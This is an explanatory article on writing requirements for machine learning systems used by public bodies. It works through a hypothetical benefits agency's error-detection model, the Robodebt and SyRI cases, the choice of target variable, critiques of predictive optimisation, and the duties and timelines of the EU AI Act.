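# Requirements engineering for high-stakes machine learning in public bodies: turning legal, ethical and organisational constraints into specifications

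## What a requirement is and what machine learning changes

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that defines what a system must achieve and how to check whether it has. Public bodies increasingly need it for systems built with machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Tax authorities use such systems to pick returns for audit, and other agencies use them to decide which cases an official reads first. The stakes are high because a wrong output can lead to an investigation or a delayed payment, and the person affected cannot switch to another tax office or benefits agency.

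A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a year, and 700 of them contain a material error, meaning a mistake large enough to change what the applicant should receive. Caseworkers read the applications and refer 1,000 for investigation, and the investigators find errors in 400 of the 700. The other 300 go through unnoticed, while 600 people whose applications were in order have to answer an investigator's questions. The agency wants to use a model as decision support. The model would propose which applications to refer, and a caseworker would see its output and still formally make the decision.

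### The world and the machine

Before the agency asks anyone to build the model, it has to distinguish requirements, specifications and domain assumptions, which people mix up in everyday speech. A *requirement* is a condition that must hold in the world for the system to be acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is the written statement of what the system itself must do so that, given the facts of its setting, the requirements hold. Those facts are the *domain assumptions*. For the agency, they include how often applications contain errors and how carefully caseworkers read the model's output.

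The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out this distinction in the 1990s. In the notation that later writers mostly use, the relation is

D, S ⊢ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol means entailment. As Jackson (1997) explained in *The meaning of requirements*, if the setting has the properties in D and the machine behaves as S demands, then R must follow, and nobody should need any further knowledge of the setting to deduce it. Zave has since written that for requirements the environment is not merely the most important thing, "it is the only thing".

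*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a turnstile at a zoo entrance as its worked example. The zoo's requirement is that nobody enters without paying, or more exactly, that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The computer that controls the turnstile cannot enforce this directly, because it receives no signal when a visitor enters. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile make this sufficient: every entry follows a push of its own, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. The computer can therefore meet the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. That instruction is a specification. It mentions only what the computer can detect or control, so it does not mention entries.

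The deduction holds only if the two facts are true. If visitors can climb over the barrier, the computer may meet its specification while people still get in free. Some requirements also cannot be met by any program. Jackson imagined a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request once the passenger who made it has got out. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so the customer must either change the equipment or drop the requirement. A benefits agency that wants to investigate only deliberate fraud has much the same problem if its records contain errors but no evidence of intent.

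False assumptions in software specifications have killed people. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* describes the case of Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The plane's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, were rightly required never to engage in the air. The software could not directly detect whether the plane was in the air, so the specification blocked the reversers unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet and windy runway, neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, so the software blocked the reversers, exactly as specified. *Machine Learning in Production* considers incorrect assumptions a far more pressing problem in discussions of safety and fairness than the coding mistakes that get most of engineers' attention.

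Jackson borrowed two terms from grammar that help identify such assumptions. A requirement is in the optative mood, which expresses a wish, and a domain assumption is in the indicative, which states a fact. "Caseworkers check every flagged application" could be either. If the agency records it as a fact but nobody gives caseworkers the time to do the checks, the specification relies on something that is only a wish. Jackson added that the facts must describe the setting as it will be once the system is running, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. Caseworkers who read every page today may stop once a model has sorted the applications.

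Requirements also differ in form. A *functional requirement* states what must happen, for instance that every flagged application reaches a caseworker within two working days. A *quality requirement* states how well it must happen, for instance that a caseworker can find the reason for a flag in under a minute. A *constraint*, in the engineer's narrow sense, limits how the system may be built, for instance by keeping applicants' data on the agency's own servers. Jackson used "requirement" mostly for the functional kind, which would exclude much of what matters to a public body. Constraints deserve some suspicion, since they can impose a solution that somebody merely prefers. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, counted a design restriction as legitimate if something in the setting justifies it. For example, insisting on Java is reasonable for a customer whose only maintenance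 staff are Java programmers.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The agency has in mind a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. To make one, developers collect past applications and label each "error" or "no error". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers test the model on labelled applications that they kept out of training.

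The model gives each new application a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system flags the application if the score exceeds a threshold that people choose. Many choose 0.5, as Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, but the agency can choose another value. If it has staff for 1,000 investigations a year, it could set the threshold so that the system flags about 1,000 applications a year. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of an error only if developers have adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies.

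A *confusion matrix* counts how flags and facts line up. It works for human decisions as well as for a model's, and this is the one for the agency's caseworkers:

| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not referred | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from it.

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly have the property in question: 700 of 10,000, or 7%.
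- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- *Recall* is the share of the cases deserving a flag that got one: 400 of 700, or 57%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of the cases not deserving a flag that got one anyway: 600 of 9,300, or 6.5%.

The reassuring 6.5% and the much less reassuring 60% of investigations that find nothing are both calculated from the same 600 people. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is an even worse guide, because the caseworkers score 91% while an agency that never investigated anyone would score 93%.

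Precision also depends on something outside the model:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a clearer application form cuts the errors from 700 a year to 200. At unchanged recall and false positive rate, the agency would find about 114 of the 200 errors and wrongly refer about 632 of the 9,800 sound applications. Precision would drop from 40% to about 15%. In practice the other two rates would probably change too, since a better form removes some kinds of error before others. The system would still meet a specification that fixed only recall and the false positive rate. But the requirement that investigators spend most of their time on applications worth investigating would be further from being met, because a domain assumption had stopped being true.

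A real agency would not have the whole table, because it learns the truth only about applications it investigates. It can count the 400 and the 600, but it could estimate the 300 only by investigating a random sample of the 9,000 applications that nobody referred.

Recall and precision alone do not determine whether a system is acceptable. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Daniel Berry imagines a program that looks for stop signs in 1,000 images, 200 of which contain one. It returns 400 images, 190 of them correctly, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 47.5%. That is useful for collecting training pictures, because a person can throw out the 210 wrong ones after looking through 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same program's false alarms would cause sudden stops in traffic. The agency likewise needs to distinguish a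 wrong flag that takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time from one that freezes somebody's rent money, and a precision target is incomplete unless it specifies which of them it governs.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

In ordinary software, a lawyer and a programmer can find the line of code that applies a rule. If applicants with savings above a limit get no payment, some line compares savings with the limit. A trained model has no such line because its behaviour comes from its parameters. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) argue in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* that reviewers can judge a model's legality only indirectly, by measuring what it does.

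Machine learning also changes what it means for software to be correct. *Machine Learning in Production* contrasts a classifier with a function that computes the next calendar date. A single wrong date means the function has a bug, but a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a classifier, because no rule exists that gives the right output for every input. If there were such a rule, developers would program it directly. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* and concluded that requirements engineers now have to understand performance measures before they can state even a functional requirement.

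To fill this gap, Berry proposes that a specification for a learned system consist of measures, acceptable values for them, and enough about the context to justify those values. One natural yardstick is human performance on the same task, which here would mean matching or beating the caseworkers' 40% precision and 57% recall. But Berry acknowledges that deciding whether a system meets its specification will be a matter of judgement, and asks what should happen if one measure just misses its threshold while all the others beat theirs. A public body with a supplier under contract needs to settle this beforehand rather than discuss it when it happens, as an engineering team could.

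Requirements are also hard to measure, because much of what a public body cares about cannot be observed directly. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats fairness and robustness as abstract constructs that people can assess only through observable proxies, such as a bias metric or accuracy on a chosen dataset. Every proxy rests on assumptions, so a system can score well and still fail the requirement. Averages can mislead in the same way. *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example of an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to recognise wheelchair users.

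Another problem is that nobody knows in advance what a model can achieve. The agency may ask for 60% precision at the current recall and discover, after months of work, that application forms do not hold enough information to deliver it. Requirements can also conflict. Hanson and colleagues cite experiments in which better privacy protection made fairness worse, and they conclude that developers cannot promise particular values on such measures before they have trained and compared models. Researchers have not solved these problems. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) mapped 126 studies in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* and found specification among the most common difficulties.

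Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, consider complete specification in advance unrealistic and build their method around failures. They search a simulator for realistic situations in which a system breaks a requirement. Their automatic braking system, for example, failed to brake properly for some children and in some bad weather. After each failure, developers change the system (S), restate the requirement (R), or spell out the conditions under which the system may operate (D). When a model fails to meet a requirement, a public body can restate it if it is a target the body set itself, but not if it is a statutory duty.

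Some requirements, though, are clear before anyone collects data. Giunchiglia and colleagues point to a road-scene dataset with 243 logical rules, one of which is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every threshold tested, at least 89% of the predictions from six advanced models broke at least one rule. In a second test, they trained models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can never be lower over a longer period, yet two of the four kinds of model broke that rule for about 20% of patients and the other two for over 99%. The kind with the fewest violations was also the least accurate at the five-year mark, so nobody could have identified it from accuracy alone. The agency could write rules of this sort at the start, for example that a score should not rise merely because an applicant sent in a document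 the agency had asked for.

### Why public bodies specify early all the same

A public body can seldom respond to this uncertainty by experimenting first and writing requirements afterwards. A private developer might do so, and *Machine Learning in Production* accepts very light documentation for low-risk projects. A public body's finance department releases money against a plan, and the plan for the agency's model has to cover investigators as well as software, because investigating 2,000 referrals a year costs roughly twice as much as investigating 1,000. Suppliers bid on a written description that becomes the basis of the contract, and the agency may have to pay later for anything the description leaves out. An impact assessment, in which a public body works out beforehand whom a system could harm, needs definite information, such as how many people with sound applications will face an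 investigation. Officials may use only the powers that the law gives them, and a lawyer cannot say whether those powers cover the model until someone has said what it will do and with which data. Hanson and colleagues add that organisations must show they considered the law while designing a model, an expectation they find in the EU AI Act and elsewhere.

A specification written early can still be revised. Easterbrook describes developers who fix the requirements at the start and deliver something useless, and others who write nothing down and never converge on a product. Easterbrook considers any statement of the problem an approximation, worth writing at any stage and certain to need revision.

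### Legal, ethical and organisational constraints

How far the agency may revise a demand depends on where the demand came from. Public bodies use "constraint" for anything that limits which systems are acceptable, and call constraints legal, ethical or organisational according to their source. These labels don't determine a requirement's form, which engineers use to classify it. For example, a legal duty to notify applicants produces a functional requirement.

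The ban on discrimination is a legal constraint, so it binds the agency whether or not the agency agrees with it. A court or regulator decides what the ban means in a particular case, often long after the model has gone into use. Until then, as Hanson and colleagues stress, the agency's lawyers can only estimate what the court or regulator will decide. They may have good arguments for several ways of measuring discrimination, and a good result on any of them makes compliance plausible but does not prove it.

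An ethical constraint might be the agency's decision not to investigate people over errors that its own confusing form made likely, even where the law would allow it. No outside authority will rule on whether that decision was right. Hanson and colleagues observe that developers can therefore argue for a standard of their own, but that this does not make ethics merely subjective. Without an outside ruling, someone inside the agency has to make the decision and record their reasons.

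The agency's capacity for 1,000 investigations a year is an organisational constraint. Managers can check it by counting staff and can raise it with more funding. They can also reconsider the ethical commitment, provided they do so openly and give reasons. They cannot change the ban on discrimination. If a court later reads the ban more strictly than the agency's lawyers did, a model that met every figure in its specification may turn out to have been unlawful from its first day in use.

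## Deciding whether the system may be built and what it should predict

The agency can avoid some surprises in court by settling five questions before anyone collects data: what the system is for, which law lets the agency pursue that purpose in this way, which official decision the model would inform, what happens to people after the model flags them, and what exactly the model should predict. It should settle them in that order because each answer limits the options for the next.

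Suppose the agency's purpose is to pay every applicant the correct amount, and its statute lets officials check any application and correct the payment. A caseworker decides whether to refer an application to an investigator, who asks the applicant for documents while payments continue. A suitable model for this decision would predict material errors. If managers want payments to stop during an investigation, the agency also needs a legal power to suspend them, and a wrong flag harms the applicant far more. If the purpose is to punish fraud, material error is the wrong thing to predict.

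### Robodebt: an unlawful rule in software

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced it to a 2015 budget measure for recovering supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on a calculation called income averaging.

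Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Averaging spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then stops work, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the student's income is A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have left A$6,500 undeclared while on benefits and receives a demand for a debt that does not exist. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

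Under Robodebt, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported. The inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored advice about the scheme's legality, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging.

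Robodebt used a fixed rule that an official could have applied on paper, not a model trained on past cases. Better programming would not have helped, since the software carried out the rule its owners had chosen. The rule relied on the false domain assumption that earnings were steady, and the law did not allow officials to raise debts on that basis. A few hand-worked examples and honest legal advice would have exposed both problems before anyone wrote code. Such a rule could be harder to spot in a machine learning system. A model trained on debts that officials had calculated by averaging would learn to reproduce them, but its code would not contain the division by 26.

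### SyRI: a lawful aim and a disproportionate system

A statute authorising a system does not settle whether it may be built. The Dutch parliament had given SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) an explicit legal basis from 2014. Municipalities and national agencies used it to link their records and look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The software awarded points for each risk indicator, with more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off as a potential hit. Analysts then reviewed the hits and issued "risk reports" on people they considered worth investigating.

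A coalition of civil society groups sued the state over the SyRI legislation. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is useful to anyone planning a similar system, because the judges accepted much of the government's case before ruling against it. They agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, since the government had put welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and a billion euros. They did not require advance proof that SyRI worked or consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. The legislation failed on proportionality, because it did not strike the fair balance between the state's aims and the intrusion into private life that Article 8 of the convention requires.

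The main obstacle was secrecy. The government disclosed neither the indicators nor the model, and it had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a report on them. The judges could therefore not check whether the indicators were valid or whether the model discriminated. Because SyRI applied risk profiles to large amounts of personal data, they saw a real risk that it would make biased connections, for instance based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. They held that using SyRI only in so-called problem districts, as the government had done, was not necessarily unlawful in itself. Human review of the hits did not reassure them, because how analysts made the final selection was also secret. They found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the law excluded from SyRI, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed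 all the data it linked. The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

The judges also held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it did not have to lead to an investigation. The ministry could keep the report for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The benefits agency should therefore treat storing a flag as a separate action, and decide who may see the flag and when to delete it.

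As far as the court could establish, SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, so its designers could at least have published a list of indicators and points. The judges' central question was what facts justify treating somebody as a higher risk, and a benefits agency with a trained model would find that harder to answer.

### Choosing what to predict

A SyRI risk report could mean fraud, unlawful use of public money or a breach of labour law. An agency that trains a model has to be more precise, because the model learns from labels on past cases. The *target variable* is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, and it stands in for what the public body wants to know. The benefits agency has at least three candidates:

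| Target variable | Who decided the label in past cases | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Made an error" | An investigator who compared the application with evidence | The payment may be wrong, for whatever reason |
| "Was investigated" | A caseworker who referred the application | Caseworkers would probably refer this application |
| "Committed fraud" | An official or court that found intent | The applicant may have deceived the agency |

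"Was investigated" is the easiest label to collect, because every application has one, but it records the caseworkers' decision and not whether the application contained an error. Of the 1,000 applications that caseworkers referred, 600 were in order, and the 300 errors they missed would be labelled "not investigated". A model that predicted this label with 100% accuracy would therefore find errors with 40% precision and 57% recall, the same as the caseworkers. Amsterdam's label "investigation-worthy" raises a similar question about whose judgement a model is learning.

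Predicting "committed fraud" fits the purpose of punishing deception, but it changes the model's precision and the consequences of a wrong flag. Suppose that 40 of the 10,000 applications are fraudulent. A model with the caseworkers' recall and false positive rate would find about 23 of them and wrongly place about 643 other people under suspicion of a crime, a precision of about 3%. The records may also reflect whom the agency chose to prosecute more than who deceived it.

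"Made an error" is the target that best matches the aim of paying the correct amount, but it combines honest mistakes with deception, so a caseworker who reads a high score as a sign of dishonesty is misusing it. If the agency has decided not to investigate people over errors that its own confusing form made likely, it has to leave those errors out of the target. Otherwise the model will learn to flag the people the agency meant to spare. The label is also incomplete. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Ads* that a tax authority learns what an audit would have recovered only by carrying one out, and the benefits agency likewise has no label for claims it never checked.

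Lawyers and senior officials have to approve the target, since it determines whom the agency investigates and on what suspicion. Technical teams often choose it while trying to make a vague goal workable. Passi and Barocas described this process in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), after six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The team wanted to find better sales leads for car dealers, and after several reformulations the task became predicting people's credit scores. Passi and Barocas concluded that such teams negotiate how to define the problem as they work and rarely discuss the ethics of it explicitly.

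The choice of target can make a system biased even when its predictions are accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The tool predicted medical costs in place of medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The tool predicted costs quite well for both groups, so checking its accuracy on costs would have found little wrong. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined costs with health, the measured bias fell by 84%.

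Developers who check only whether a model predicts its target will miss mistakes like this. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) borrow the social-science concept of validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. They propose questions for teams to discuss and document when deciding whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. The benefits agency could start by asking how a correct prediction of the target could lead to a wrong decision about an applicant.

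### The case against predicting individual outcomes

Some critics doubt that a better target is enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes, where those predictions are then used to make decisions about them. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend fits the definition, but software that applies hand-written eligibility rules does not. Wang and colleagues argue for presuming such systems illegitimate until their developers justify them.

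Wang and colleagues argue that developers win acceptance by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system has to deliver at least those. This argument does not rely on any particular theory of legitimacy. They then describe seven shortcomings that, in their view, come from the modelling process itself and have no technical fix.

Several problems can make a system's predictions less accurate. The system may predict something other than what officials care about, as when a tool predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. The training cases may differ from the people the system later judges. In some places that used one American pre-trial tool, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, and courts detained too many people as a result. People may also change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. Finally, some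 outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, could use 137 pieces of information, but a simple formula using two of them did nearly as well.

An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. For example, a student may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, and extra tutoring would not help. A decision can also change the predicted outcome. Setting a higher bail amount, for example, can make reoffending more likely. Fairness criteria can also conflict, because when two groups have different base rates, a model whose scores match observed frequencies in both groups generally cannot have equal false positive rates. Letting people properly contest decisions reduces efficiency, because someone has to explain the model to them, correct their data and review their appeals.

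To test the argument, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles and other documents, found 47 potential examples and studied eight especially consequential ones. They found evidence of every shortcoming in every system, but for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and shortcoming the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They attribute this largely to secretive developers and a lack of research. We also cannot infer from eight high-profile systems how often a modest, well-run one would fail. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues no longer called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" and argued instead that it fails "on its own terms".

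Supporters of prediction have replied that some policy problems require only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare these problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the decision does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case in which officials could choose the best action without knowing its effects.

The benefits agency's model is a borderline case under the definition. A material error is already in the application when it arrives, so the model would estimate a present fact that an investigator can check. This weakens the objection about unpredictable futures, but the objections about targets, unrepresentative data and appeals still apply. A model that predicted which applicants would commit fraud next year would be open to all seven objections.

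A more common defence is that officials have the same faults. The agency's caseworkers do, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical formulas with expert judgement in 1954, many studies have found that the formulas predict at least as well as the experts. Henderson and colleagues add that a formal system may be easier to correct than informal habits, because analysts can work out why it made a decision.

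This defence answers some of the objections. If nobody can foresee a spur-of-the-moment crime, that is no reason to prefer a judge's guess to a model's. But an applicant can explain an odd-looking figure to a caseworker, who may then change their mind, while a model uses only the data its developers gave it. Caseworkers also make different mistakes, whereas a single model repeats its mistake across all 10,000 applications. And if a model is no better than the caseworkers, the agency does not get the improvement that was supposed to justify the expense and the intrusion. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

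The agency should also compare the model with options other than its present practice. Wang and colleagues suggest written priority categories, formulas simple enough to work out by hand, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. They also suggest fixing the institution itself, which for the agency could mean a clearer application form. If a new form cut the errors from 700 to 200, it would prevent more errors than the caseworkers now catch, without putting anyone under investigation.

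### What the EU AI Act bans and what it treats as high-risk

For a public body in the European Union, some answers are already in the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
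- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- generating sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the last ban in July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

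Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions, and a benefits agency needs to look closely at two of the bans. The ban on social scoring covers rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. An agency that scored applicants on their social media activity would be taking a serious legal risk. The ban on crime prediction applies when the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, so a model that used personal characteristics to predict who will commit it could fall under the ban. A model that looks for contradictions within an application is much less likely to.

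If the Act does not ban a use, the agency checks Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover this entry in a separate section. The agency uses its model to find errors that change what an applicant should receive, so it should expect the entry to apply.

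Describing the model as decision support does not stop it from being classified as high-risk, because human involvement has no effect on the classification under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, says that a supplier also cannot avoid the label by splitting a system into modules.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorted incoming forms by type might qualify. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the exemption is not available for profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. In the SyRI case, both sides agreed that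 linking files to find people at higher risk met this definition. A model that scores applicants will almost certainly meet it too.

The 2026 amendments did not make this test easier for the agency, because the paragraphs they added to Article 6 concern safety components in products. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, though with less paperwork. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems on the list until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

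The AI Act does not forbid a project by classifying it as high-risk, and a project outside that class can still be unlawful. For example, under the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Such a system would still have to comply with Article 8 of the human rights convention, which SyRI failed to do before the Act existed.

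### Findings that should stop a project

The agency should stop before requesting any data if it finds that:

- no law clearly allows officials to take the action that would follow a flag, or its own lawyers have advised that the action is unlawful
- the rule behind the system gives wrong results when somebody works through ordinary cases by hand
- the AI Act bans the intended use
- the only available target records what officials did in the past, or accuses people of something the records cannot establish
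- nobody can say what would happen to a flagged person, or the agency lacks the staff to do it properly
- the agency would be unable to tell people why the system flagged them, or unwilling to let an independent reviewer examine how it works
- a clearer form, a simple written rule or random checks would serve the purpose about as well with less intrusion

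## Turning laws and rules into requirements

If none of those findings applies, the agency can start working out what the law requires of the system. Few of the laws that apply mention software, and those few use words like "appropriate" and "relevant", which a developer cannot test directly. The agency's lawyers and engineers have to list the laws that bind the agency, then turn individual provisions into statements that somebody can check.

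### The AI Act's duties and who owes them

The AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. An agency that buys a finished product is usually only a deployer. An agency that commissions a model and puts it into service under its own name is both and must meet both sets of duties.

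Articles 8 to 15 set out what a high-risk system must be like, and Article 8 merely requires compliance with the other seven. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split those seven into 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted the requirements by whether they address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or demand a document:

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
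|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: automatic logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

More than two thirds of the requirements concern how the provider works or what it writes down. An agency can put most of these into a project plan before a model exists, although some of the documents will have gaps until there are test results. The 27 requirements about AI-specific risks are harder to specify early. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy without setting a figure.

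The split is approximate. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on that category was 0.61, and one pair's was only 0.46. Lawyers might well have classified some requirements differently.

Schnitzer and colleagues also derived a list of 40 AI-specific risks from the text, including officials' tendency to over-rely on a system's output. They present the list as a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to look for all known and foreseeable risks. It omits changes in the cases a system receives, because Articles 9 to 15 do not explicitly address them. The benefits agency would face this risk if a clearer form reduced the number of errors and the model's precision fell as a result.

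Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The agency must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, check any input data it controls, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system on them. Public authorities must also register their use of most listed systems and carry out the impact assessment that Article 27 requires.

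### A later deadline and a single standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for listed systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. News reports and law firms give different adoption dates because Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026, the Council of member states approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal, which publishes the authoritative text of EU law, uses 8 July in the title. It published the regulation on 24 July, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

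The Act generally applies to systems already in service on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launched its model in the spring of 2027 could therefore wait until August 2030 if it did not change the design significantly. Planning on this would be unwise, because engineers would later have to add logs and documentation to a running system, and lawyers would have to decide whether each round of retraining counted as a significant change.

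In the regulation's preamble, the European Union attributes the delay partly to missing standards. A *harmonised standard* supplies technical detail that the Act leaves out. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it requests a standard from the European standards bodies, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers have a strong incentive to follow such a standard because, according to the Commission's request to the standards bodies, the law presumes that a system conforming to a referenced standard meets Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them.

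By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, was available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable on 14 October. The standard covers quality management, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17. An agency acting as provider can now look up how to organise its procedures, but not how accurate a model must be or how closely its data must resemble the applicants. The writers of the remaining standards will help to settle those questions, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the openness of their work is in dispute.

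### Data protection and equality law

Older laws already apply to the agency, despite the postponement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the agency needs a lawful basis for using personal data, may not reuse data for an incompatible purpose, and may process only what the purpose requires. It must also tell people what it does with their data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

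Article 22 may still apply to the agency even if a caseworker signs each decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If the agency's caseworkers referred 990 of every 1,000 flagged applications, an applicant could argue that the model had made the decision. Lawyers could still dispute whether a referral affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The agency can prepare for the argument by adding a requirement to record how often caseworkers decide not to refer a flagged application and, if they almost never do, to find out why.

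Equality law prohibits discrimination, and in some countries it also obliges public bodies to look for it. In Great Britain, authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination whenever they carry out their functions. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to machine learning in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), in which Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition to compare people in public places with a watchlist.

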